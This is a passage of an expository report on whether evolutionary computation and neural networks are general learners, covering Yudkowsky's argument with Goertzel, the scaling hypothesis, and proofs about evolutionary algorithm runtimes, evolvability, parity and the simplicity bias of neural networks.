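Yudkowsky complained that evolution uses an unreasonable amount of computation, and Sutton replies, in effect, that the amount becomes reasonable if we wait. If the price of computation halves every two years, it falls by a factor of about a thousand in 20 years. That makes the method cheaper to run but no more general by Yudkowsky's definition, and it barely helps on problems that need exponentially more computation as they grow. Sutton's lesson therefore depends on the computation needed for speech, vision and Go growing much more slowly.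 History suggests it does, but he gives no reason to expect the same of every problem.

### Gwern on learning from text

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern had better evidence than Cannell because he could point to a single trained model. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but given a few examples in its input, it could do arithmetic, translate into English or unscramble anagrams without any change to its weights.

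Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a suitable, fairly uniform architecture, they can get more sophisticated behaviour just by training ever larger networks on enough varied data. Under this hypothesis, the behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the data.

His account of how this happens uses bits per character, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. These are his approximate figures for the later stages:

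| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| How often each letter and space occurs | 5 |
| Words, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | below 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | 2 |
| A few sentences at a time that sound human | 1 to 2 |
| Human performance | 0.7 |

In Yudkowsky's terms, text is a lock that clicks, because each improvement lowers the error, though later improvements lower it by less. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" loses one bit in 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character. Contradictions between distant sentences add less than a hundredth of that to the error, so a network needs a great deal of text before it gains much from avoiding them.

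Gwern also suggests why a network would learn rules instead of memorising its data. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space an addition procedure would take up, so memorising is easier at first. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and eventually the network needs less space to predict them with the procedure. Gwern offers this as a conjecture, and notes that researchers still debate why large networks generalise so well.

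Gwern argues that a model that predicted text as well as people do would need to understand a lot, but he acknowledges that many algorithms, including AIXI, are universal in theory and useless in practice. Training might have needed more text than exists, or the network might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He answers that GPT-3 kept improving at about the rate OpenAI had expected from earlier, smaller models. This is evidence about whether such training is practical, which the universality theorems could not provide.

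The loss falls slowly as computation grows, however. In the formula Gwern uses, the loss is 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would reduce the loss to 1.24, and halving GPT-3's loss would take about 1.9 million times as much. Gwern did not know which new abilities a given reduction would bring, and knew of no one who did.

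In 2004, Gwern was highly sceptical that any general algorithm would improve if researchers simply gave it more computation. By 2020 he conceded, "I was wrong and they were right." In a follow-up two years later, he reported that "the curves have not bent".

### Clune's algorithms that generate AI

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, gave evolution a larger part in *AI-GAs* (2019). He argued that most researchers were following a "manual" path to general AI, inventing its components one at a time in the hope that somebody would eventually assemble them. He listed dozens of possible components and doubted that the list was complete. Even 30 components with two versions each would allow more than a billion combinations, and a version that works well with some components may fail with others. Yudkowsky had set AI researchers a similar task in 2002 when he called for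 combining many processes into "one big K".

Clune proposed handing this work to an AI-generating algorithm, which would have to do three things:

- search for network architectures
- search for the learning algorithms that train them
- create the environments in which they learn.

He considered the last of these the hardest and the least studied.

He argues that this can work because Darwinian evolution, which he calls "remarkably unintelligent", has already produced the human mind from simple replicators. He repeated the point in a 2021 interview with UBC Computer Science, where he called evolution a very simple algorithm and the brain the most intelligent learning algorithm we know of.

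Clune admits that evolution on Earth needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and that it is an open question whether researchers will have enough computing power to reproduce the essential part. Goertzel would call natural evolution general, and Yudkowsky would call it generic. Evolution shows that a generic method can produce a general learner. Yudkowsky never denied this, since he believed that evolution had produced human intelligence. His dispute with Cannell, Gwern and Clune can therefore only be about how much computation this takes.

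Clune thought his path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain. GPT-3 falls between the two. People designed its architecture and training procedure, which include several items from Clune's list, such as attention, skip connections and the Adam optimiser, but its knowledge of language came from training. In the abstract of a later talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune includes pre-training on unlabelled data among the likely essential ingredients of his approach.

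### Is the knowledge base the method or the model?

Whether any of this refutes Yudkowsky depends on what counts as the "knowledge base" in his test. Suppose that training a network takes a million units of computation, that the trained network then solves any new problem in one unit, and that solving a problem without it takes 1,000. If the knowledge base is the untrained method, solving the first problem with the network takes 1,000,001 units, far more than solving it without, but if the knowledge base is the trained network, it takes one unit, a thousandth as much as solving it without.

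Several details in the 2002 posts suggest that Yudkowsky meant the untrained method. He introduced the symbol K, taken from Goertzel, as a "knowledge/program base", so a program that has learned nothing can be a knowledge base. He also called neural networks and evolutionary computation "black-box processes", and explained that Goertzel saw them as strong patterns because they are "relatively simple". That description fits a few pages of training code, but not a trained network with millions of weights, let alone 175 billion.

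Other passages fit the trained model better. Yudkowsky gives credit to "processes or learned complexity" that make problems more tractable, and in the next day's post he defines general intelligence as "system complexity and knowledge". He also describes K as "a process already computed". If the computation that went into K is in the past, it doesn't count toward the computation needed for the next problem. People who use a trained network make the same assumption about its training.

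Yudkowsky's earlier usage weakly supports the same conclusion. In a 1999 message, he distinguished a "knowledge base" from "intelligence" and thought the difference was obvious most of the time. In that sense, a knowledge base would be learned or stored content. But by 2002 he was willing to build K out of processes, so he had evidently stopped using the term so narrowly.

On balance, the text suggests that Yudkowsky meant the untrained method, mainly because his remark about simplicity makes no sense if he meant a trained model. But he stated his test broadly enough to cover trained models too, and he did not consider one that had learned about a wide range of subjects. He could therefore have been right about the untrained method even if GPT-3 or a successor passes the test.

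The training method itself might also count as general, though less directly. Yudkowsky wanted general intelligence to make "expertise spaces" tractable as well as problems, which means that acquiring expertise should be feasible. Training GPT-3, a model with broad expertise, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. That would have taken almost 900,000 years at the speed IBM gives for Deep Blue, but by 2020 one company could pay for it. Nobody has built a comparable model by writing out its knowledge by hand. If such a model is general, then gradient descent has made it feasible to turn an untrained network into a general one, and the method deserves some of the credit that Yudkowsky withheld.

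### Yudkowsky's later statements

In 2008 Yudkowsky was still unenthusiastic about neural networks. In an essay on logical and connectionist AI, he noted that they had failed to produce real AI for 30 years, though he drew no conclusion from this alone. His main complaint was that people still advertised them as a revolutionary new idea. He was no less critical of AI based on hand-written symbols and rules, which he thought would not yield general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon".

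That year he also defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, a phrase MIRI later adopted, so he still counted the use of resources. But in a chapter on global risks, he acknowledged that neural networks and evolutionary programming had grown more powerful over the decades. He objected to them there on safety grounds, because the user of a neural network can't see how it reaches its decisions and an evolved program may do things that nobody asked for.

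DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero provided the next test. It had a single network without hand-crafted features, learned from no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky treated the result as evidence in his long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could become vastly more capable very quickly. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson doubted that architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, which supported Yudkowsky.

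AlphaGo Zero does not fit well with Yudkowsky's 2002 expectation that generic methods would contribute little towards patterns as strong as Kasparov's. It started with the rules, a network and a search procedure, and learned patterns better than any human player's. Yudkowsky pointed out, correctly, that it "clearly isn't a general AI", since the trained model only played Go. But he also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

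He made a broader admission in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled telling people that stacking more layers of transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models, would not lead all the way to general AI. He then said that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm was going to take us". But he did not mention the argument with Goertzel or withdraw the distinction between generic and general.

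In a TED talk the same year, he made a "wild guess" that AI would surpass humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". If zero is possible, training larger networks with existing methods could produce general intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his 2002 chapter, where he argued that a general AI needs a carefully designed system of specialised processes. He could perhaps reply that a large network develops such processes during training, but then the designer does not have to supply them.

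His most recent definition is looser than the one from 2002. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, calls an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. It acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no way yet to measure the range. This definition does not mention computing power, which was the whole basis of his disagreement with Goertzel.

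### Sublime's case against neural networks

Some researchers remained unconvinced by the language models. Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, argues in *The AI Race* (2024) that deep neural networks are "poor candidates" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because of the nature of the technology. He submitted the paper in August 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. He expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, with common sense, basic reasoning and long-term memory.

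One of Sublime's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*. It beat top players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it knew. When given another race, it did nothing. Even weak human players can cope with a new map. Sublime is right that this trained model adapted badly, but that is a limit of what it had learned. People could use the same method to train another network on other maps.

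His estimate of AlphaGo Zero's experience is more damaging. He puts its training at 196 million games, which would take a person 44,750 years of continuous play at two hours a game. Measured by the number of examples it needs, AlphaGo Zero learns very slowly, and its later victories do not change that. Language models also read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime.

Some of Sublime's other points are now outdated. He contrasts AGI with "the vast majority" of current AI, which he describes as limited to one task or a handful. That was already a poor description of GPT-4, and by 2026 the leading models, which are still deep neural networks, write long programs, solve hard mathematical problems and use other software. These abilities make it difficult to maintain that networks lack basic reasoning, and they also make Moravec's view that networks are unsuited to long chains of inference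 outdated.

However, Sublime sets a very high standard by describing AGI as a system that could do any intellectual task a human can, faster and better. A model could fall well short of this and still make a wide range of problems easier to solve, which is all Yudkowsky's test requires.

Sublime's demand for long-term memory has held up better. He wants a system to remember past problems and their solutions so that it doesn't repeat mistakes. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its input, but its weights normally stay the same while people use it. Developers get around this by letting the model save notes and read them later. The notes help only if the model finds the right one and applies it, whereas training would change how it approaches every later problem.

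## Which problems the methods provably make easier

Sublime and the writers he disagrees with argue from particular trained systems. Other work proves how much computation evolutionary algorithms and neural networks need on exactly defined classes of problems. These proofs test Yudkowsky's claim that the two methods make problems hardly any easier, and whether it holds depends heavily on the class.

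### One parent and one child

The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002), in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm*, worked out how long the algorithm takes on several kinds of problem.

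Suppose there is a hidden target string and the score is the number of bits that match it. The chance that one particular wrong bit flips while all the others stay as they are is

(1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which is at least 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. If k bits are wrong, fixing any of them is an improvement, so the chance of improving is at least k/(e·n) and the average wait is at most e·n/k tries. Adding up the waits from k = n down to k = 1 gives

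e·n·(1/n + … + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1)

which for large n is about e·n·ln n. For 100 bits, e·n·ln n is about 1,250 (the full sum is 1,410), whereas blind guessing needs about 10³⁰ tries. The true average is lower still, because a random string starts with about half its bits correct. A formula that Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) derive in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* puts it near 1,070. Most of those tries come late. With 50 wrong bits the algorithm improves about every four tries, but the last wrong bit alone takes about 270.

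On this problem, a generic method with no built-in knowledge cuts the work by a factor of about 10²⁷, so the claim that such methods "don't make the problem much more tractable" is false here. But someone who knows that each bit counts separately can flip the bits one at a time, keep every flip that helps, and finish within 101 tries, about a tenth of what evolution needs.

Ingo Wegener, one of the three who analysed the algorithm, considered it beyond doubt that a method designed for a problem should beat a generic one. In *On the design and analysis of evolutionary algorithms*, he defends generic methods when nobody has the time, money or skill to design a special algorithm, and when the only way to learn about the problem is to try things out, as with a complicated machine that has many settings.

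The bits don't have to count equally. If the score is the string read as a binary number, 1000 beats 0111, so the algorithm may lose three correct bits to gain one. It still needs only on the order of n·ln n tries, for this score and for any other that adds up a separate weight for each bit. Wegener (2000) sketches the proof in *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms*. The algorithm follows the real score, but the proof uses a different measure of progress, which counts the heavier half of the bits twice and the lighter half once. By that measure, the algorithm needs on average only a fixed number of accepted changes to make progress, whatever the weights.

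### Climbs that are gentle but too long

A similar argument covers any problem in which every string short of the best can be improved by flipping one bit. Each rise in the score then takes at most e·n tries on average, so the average total is at most e·n times the maximum number of rises. For example, suppose the score counts correct bits from the left and stops at the first wrong one. The score of a 100-bit string can rise at most 100 times, so the algorithm needs at most about 27,200 tries on average.

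Evolution can be slow even when there is always a way to improve the score, because the number of improvements along the way can be exponential. For example, a path can wind through the space of strings, one bit flip at a time, with the score rising at every step and the scores off the path leading back to its start. On the first such paths, the algorithm finished in about n³ tries for strings of n bits, because flipping three bits at once could take it to a much later part of the path. Rudolph then built paths whose shortcuts all require many simultaneous flips. On a function based on them, the expected time grows as n^(3/2) × 2^√n. For 10,000 bits that is on the order of 10³⁶ tries, and Wegener adds that restarting the algorithm does not help.

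Droste and colleagues say that several other researchers had not expected this result. Yudkowsky described the problems these methods can solve as those with a climb that has no step too big for the search to find. The result shows that the climb must also be short.

### The needle and the trap

Now suppose that one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. The algorithm accepts every child, because none is worse than its parent, so it moves at random until it finds the right string. This takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ tries, more than blind guessing, because with a mutation rate of 1/n there is a 37% chance that no bit flips and the algorithm retests the string it already has. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) gives a short proof of this running time, which Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer first estimated in 1999.

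*Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* reports that no black-box method can solve this problem in fewer than (2ⁿ + 1)/2 tries on average, because a wrong try gives no clue to the right string. Trying every string once achieves that average, and the algorithm takes about three times as long.

A deceptive landscape is far worse. In Wegener's example, a function called TRAP, the score drops by one for every 1 in the string, except that the string of all 1s has the best score. As on the first problem, the algorithm climbs quickly, but this time to the string of all 0s. From there it accepts only the string of all 1s, which it can reach only by flipping every bit at once. For 100 bits, the chance of doing so is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so random guessing would be faster by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰.

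Functions that look simple can also contain traps. Wegener and Carsten Witt turned TRAP into a function whose score depends only on single bits and pairs of bits, and the algorithm is still almost certain to need exponential time.

An enormous average number of tries can be misleading, however. For a string of 100 bits, the score (number of 1s − 49⅔)² has peaks at all 0s and all 1s, and the all-1s peak is slightly higher. A run that climbs the wrong peak is stuck for about 10²⁰⁰ tries, which makes the average enormous. But nearly half the runs climb the right one within a modest multiple of n·ln n tries, so restarting stalled runs from new random strings will soon find the best solution.

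### Settings that suit one problem and not another

The best mutation rate for even this small algorithm can vary widely between problems. *All Constant Mutation Rates for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm* (Kelley, May 2026) proves that for any mutation rate between 0 and 1, there is a problem with a single best solution for which the best rate is arbitrarily close to it. The functions used in the proof consist of "stepping stones", large sets of equally good strings, separated by wide valleys where the score is zero.

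In a version of Kelley's functions tuned to a mutation rate of 0.1, the last intermediate solution for 100-bit strings has 90 correct bits, and the algorithm must flip exactly the other ten. That takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ tries at a rate of 0.1. At the usual rate of 1/n, here 0.01, it takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰, nearly two million times as many. Neither is practical, and Kelley designed his functions for the proof, so this is no reason to abandon the usual rate. But it does mean that no fixed rate is neutral, because choosing one means guessing how far apart the good solutions are.

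The algorithm could instead vary the rate, doubling it at every try from 1/n up to 1/2 and then starting over. Wegener describes a problem on which this beats every fixed rate, and on many others it is slower by a factor of only about ln n. He also describes a problem that the fixed rate of 1/n solves in polynomial time, but on which the varying rate gets stuck in a region that its larger jumps reach and small ones would have missed.

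The rule for ties matters in the same way. When a path of equally good strings leads to the best string, an algorithm that accepts equally good children drifts to the end in about n³ tries, while one that accepts only better children needs exponential time. But the stricter algorithm does better when some side paths of equally good strings end in traps.

Crossover can also make a large difference. Suppose the score rises with the number of correct bits until only m are wrong, then drops sharply and recovers only when all are correct. Mutation alone has to fix the last m bits at once. For 100 bits and m = 5, the chance is less than one in 10 billion. But suppose two parents each have five wrong bits, all in different places. At each of those ten places, one parent has the correct bit, so a child that inherits each bit at random from either parent has every bit correct with probability 1/2¹⁰,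 or 1 in 1,024. Thomas Jansen and Wegener used this function for what Wegener calls the first proof that crossover can reduce a superpolynomial running time to a polynomial one.

The difficulty is that selection makes the parents alike, so their mistakes tend to be in the same places. Jansen and Wegener had to use crossover very rarely to keep the parents different enough for their proof. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland had earlier designed "royal road" functions to show the value of crossover, but then found that a simple evolutionary algorithm without crossover did better on them.

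### Evolution as a way of learning

All these results concern one algorithm or a close relative of it. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked more broadly which mechanisms Darwinian evolution of any kind could produce in realistic populations.

In his model, an ideal function gives the best response to each circumstance an organism meets. The organism scores +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, and its performance is its average score over those circumstances. In each generation, it produces a feasible number of mutants, and selection favours those that perform well over a feasible number of experiences. A class of functions is evolvable if some such mechanism can get as close as desired to any function in the class, with the number of generations and other resources growing only polynomially.

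For example, suppose an organism senses many yes-or-no features, each present half the time independently of the others, and its ideal behavior is to flee when a shape is both large and moving.

| Rule | Share of correct responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always flee | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| Flee if red | 1/2 | 0 |
| Flee if large | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| Flee if large and red | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| Flee if large and moving | 1 | 1 |

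If the starting rule is "always flee", adding "large" or "moving" helps more than adding "red". Once the rule contains "large", adding "moving" makes it perfect, while adding "red" doesn't help. Rules that require several features together are evolvable when all combinations of features are equally likely, as they are here.

In Valiant's model, an organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones. Selection acts only on this overall score, so it gives no indication of which responses were wrong. A learner that can only query the approximate correlation between a rule and the right answers can therefore imitate any evolutionary mechanism in the model, which is one half of Vitaly Feldman's 2008 theorem. Feldman also proved the converse, that evolution can imitate any efficient learner of this kind. Mutants can be designed to follow slightly different rules,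 so that the survivors reveal the information a query would return. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* explains that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned efficiently from such queries.

A proof that a class is evolvable shows only that some mechanism can evolve it. That mechanism may have been designed for the class, and Feldman's translation need not be natural or efficient, so a standard evolutionary algorithm might still fail. A proof that a class is not evolvable applies more broadly, because it rules out every mechanism that fits the model.

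In *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), Feldman proved that no single mechanism can evolve even rules that require several features at once, such as "large and moving", for every possible distribution of circumstances. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, notes that a mechanism that has to work for all distributions cannot reliably do even slightly better than chance on rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. But Feldman also found that these threshold rules can evolve if the sum never comes too close to the threshold and selection uses a measure of error that is not simply proportional to the size of each error. Whether evolution works can therefore depend on how candidates are scored.

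### Why correlations miss parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that can't evolve. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of three bits is their product, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1 and +1 otherwise. The last two columns show the parity multiplied by a simpler rule, where +1 means the rule is right and −1 means it is wrong.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Parity x₁x₂x₃ | Parity × x₁ | Parity × x₁x₂ |
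|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both columns add up to zero. The rule "answer x₁" is right in four of the eight cases, and so is "answer x₁x₂", even though it uses two of the three correct bits. The other bits and pairs do no better. A learner that measures correlations therefore can't distinguish a nearly complete rule from a useless one.

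With three bits, the learner can try every product, but with n bits, the parity that matters could be that of any of 2ⁿ subsets. No rule can shorten the search by correlating a little with a great many parities at once. If a rule always answers +1 or −1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to exactly 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 of them. For 100 bits, each query then rules out about 100 of some 10³⁰ possibilities.

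Yet parity is easy for a learner that looks at individual examples. Each bit is 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. If the examples are 100 → 1, 110 → 0 and 111 → 1, the first shows that bit 1 is relevant. Changing bit 2 to 1 in the second example changes the answer, so bit 2 is relevant too, and the third example shows the same for bit 3. In general, each example gives an equation, and a computer can solve 100 such equations for 100 unknowns in about a million steps.

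The difference between a million steps and about 10²⁸ queries arises because one learner has a procedure that suits the problem and the other gets only scores. It has nothing to do with how complicated parity is. Of the results here, this one agrees best with what Yudkowsky wrote about knowledge bases.

### What gradient descent can and can't find

In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest identified a general obstacle to training neural networks. They considered a network with just two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its input passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method does it in polynomial time for every set.

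This result is a limited obstacle for neural networks, because the proof concerns worst-case sets of examples and requires a network of exactly that size. The obstacle disappears once a network has as many hidden units as there are examples, because it can then memorise them, and modern networks are very large.

Parity is a more specific problem, and a bigger network does not remove it. Backpropagation seems to have an advantage over evolution because it gets a slope for every weight. With a squared error, the slope for a weight w is the average over the examples of

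2 × (output − target) × (change in the output per unit change in w)

The target affects this formula only through its average product with the last factor, which is a correlation. If the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, the typical correlation is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so the slopes are practically the same whichever of the 10³⁰ subsets is the right one. An average over a billion random examples has an error of around 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is far larger than the correlation. Detecting the correlation would take about 10³⁰ examples. Adding weights doesn't help, because the slopes for the new weights are also practically the same for every subset.

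Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, then so can a neural network of polynomial size trained by gradient descent. This includes parity, which the network can learn because it takes its examples one at a time or in very small batches, so the individual examples are not lost in an average.

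Abbe and Sandon's theorem requires a specially built starting network, whose initial weights already contain a program for learning the class. Training supplies the examples and changes the weights that the program uses as memory. In Yudkowsky's terms, most of the knowledge base is there before training begins. Siegelmann and Sontag's network is weak evidence for general learning for the same reason, because someone had to write the program into the weights. Abbe and Sandon's theorem is still much stronger than the older universality theorems, because it limits both the size of the network and the time it takes. It proves that gradient descent can carry out any efficient learning procedure, but not that gradient descent will discover one from an ordinary random start.

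### Staircases

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial account of what a network can learn without such preparation. It covers "regular" networks, whose layout and starting weights follow a uniform scheme and contain no hidden program.

Compare two targets, again with bits of +1 and −1:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The second target is much easier to learn, although it looks more complicated. Its average value is 1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, while fixing any other single bit leaves the average at zero, so the learner can pick out x₁ first. Among the inputs where x₁ is +1, the average is 2 when x₂ is +1 and 0 when x₂ is −1, so the learner can pick out x₂ next. Where both are +1, the target is 3 or 1 depending on x₃. The first target's average stays at zero when the learner fixes any one or two bits, so the learner can't pick out its bits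 one at a time.

Any function of such bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits. In the general definition, a function has the staircase property if the learner can reach the sum's longer products from its shorter ones, along a chain of growing products. Abbe and colleagues prove that regular networks can learn such functions in polynomial time. Each layer combines features that earlier layers have found, so a network that already has x₁ can combine it with x₂ to get x₁x₂.

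Suppose only three of 100 bits matter, and a learner has to test combinations one by one. For the product x₁x₂x₃ alone, it may have to try all 161,700 sets of three. With the staircase, it tests at most 100 single bits, then 99 ways to add a second and 98 ways to add a third, or 297 in all. For a product of ten bits, the maximums are about 17 trillion and 955. Real networks don't search like this, but the count shows why the missing steps matter more as the product gets longer.

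The theorem applies only to a training method that adjusts the network layer by layer and changes individual weights in turn, which is not how people normally train networks. For the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, Abbe and colleagues offer experiments in which ResNets, a standard type of deep network, also learned staircase functions. These experiments make it plausible that something like the theorem holds for ordinary training, but they don't prove it.

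The comparison with Yudkowsky's lock is this report's own, and it is close but not exact. The term x₁ is like the click of the first dial, and it makes the problem manageable in his sense. However, a dial on the lock is right or wrong by itself, whereas x₁x₂ is a new feature that the network has to build out of x₁. In both cases, the intermediate steps have to be present in the problem. Without x₁ and x₁x₂ in the target, the same network with the same training method has nothing to build on.

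## Whether real problems suit these methods

Whether neural networks and evolutionary computation are general learners depends on how often real problems have a structure that helps these methods learn, as staircase functions do and parity does not. If most real problems share such a structure, one method could do well on a wide range of them without built-in knowledge specific to each. Researchers most often propose that this structure is simplicity, meaning that the problem has a short description.

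### Real data have short descriptions

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, answer the no-free-lunch theorem by pointing to the simplicity of real data. The theorem counts all possible datasets equally, and almost all of them look like noise. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real data are often far more compressible. The file compressor bzip2 reduced a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but it needed 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled the data.

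For learning, the answers must also have a short description once the inputs are known. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained networks as compressors. For n examples with inputs X and correct labels Y, and a network p,

K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂K(p) + c)/n

where K is again Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest program length in bits. CE is the network's average error, measured by how little probability it gives to the correct labels, and c is a small constant.

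For example, 100,000 yes-or-no labels take 100,000 bits to write down. If a network gives each correct label a probability of 90%, encoding the labels using its predictions takes 0.15 bits per label, or about 15,000 bits. If the network's weights take 10,000 bits and the code to run it takes 20,000, the total is about 45,000 bits, less than half the original. With only 10,000 labels, the network and its code would take up more space than they saved.

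To make their networks small enough, the researchers trained them along only a few hundred to a few thousand random directions in weight space, then rounded the results. The networks compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets the researchers tested, and of two standard image datasets.

This proves that those labels are not random. The inequality shows that labels a network learns have a short description, but not that a network can learn all labels with a short description. Public datasets are probably also unrepresentative of problems in general, because researchers have little reason to keep a dataset on which every method fails. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like.

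### What random weights compute

Simple data help a network only if the network favours simple functions. To measure this preference, researchers set an untrained network's weights at random many times and count how often it computes each function.

Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. The other eleven give eleven different functions, such as "both inputs are 1". A setting chosen at random therefore gives one of the two simplest functions more than half the time.

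In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did the same with a network that has seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. This network can compute almost all of the 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions of those inputs. They drew up to 10 billion sets of weights, wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 outputs, and estimated its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as a program reads the string.

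All the common functions had low complexity. The most common function has a probability of about 1.1% under the formula fitted to the counts, compared with one in 3 × 10³⁸ if all functions were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, since 10 billion samples can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude.

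In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this bias to find out whether it is why networks predict well. In a ten-layer network with a particular activation function, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias. They trained networks with a strong and a weak bias on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such set of training examples, and picking one at random predicts the remaining outputs no better than chance.

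On simple targets, the networks with the weak bias made far more mistakes. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. It still failed because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so there are about a trillion times as many functions of 60 bits as of 20 bits. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two groups are equally likely overall. But if the probability halves only every two bits, the 60-bit group is about a million times as likely as the 20-bit group, and the network will usually fit its examples with a needlessly complicated function.

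Mingard and colleagues found that networks trained by gradient descent arrive at a particular function about as often as networks whose weights are drawn at random and kept only if they fit the examples. The bias therefore seems to come mostly from the network's architecture and starting weights. But drawing weights until some fit is far less efficient than training, so the bias explains which of the fitting functions a network finds, but not why training finds one so efficiently. They also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which arise during training.

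### An image network on tables of data

If simplicity is what matters, a network designed for one kind of data should also work on others. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network, which is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They fed it tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the assumption is wrong.

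The network still predicted well on new rows. Goldblum and colleagues compared its results with a guarantee that depends only on how far the trained network can be compressed:

error on new data ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n)

Here K is the network's compressed length in bits, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If a network of 2,000 bits were trained on 100,000 examples, its error on new data would, with 99% certainty, exceed its training error by at most about eight percentage points. The guarantee accounted for most of the network's actual performance on the tables, although it doesn't use any information about their subject matter.

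The test shows the network's breadth, but not that it is the best method for tables. Goldblum and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 paper by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux whose title asks why decision-tree methods still outperform deep learning on tabular data.

Goldblum and colleagues also calculate what it would take to choose a method automatically. If a program trained 100 million different models and kept the one that did best on 20,000 test examples, the winner's error on further data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. So a small amount of data is enough to choose among a very large number of methods. But if each model took an hour to train, the program would need more than 11,000 years, and they call the procedure impractical.

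### Language models before and after training

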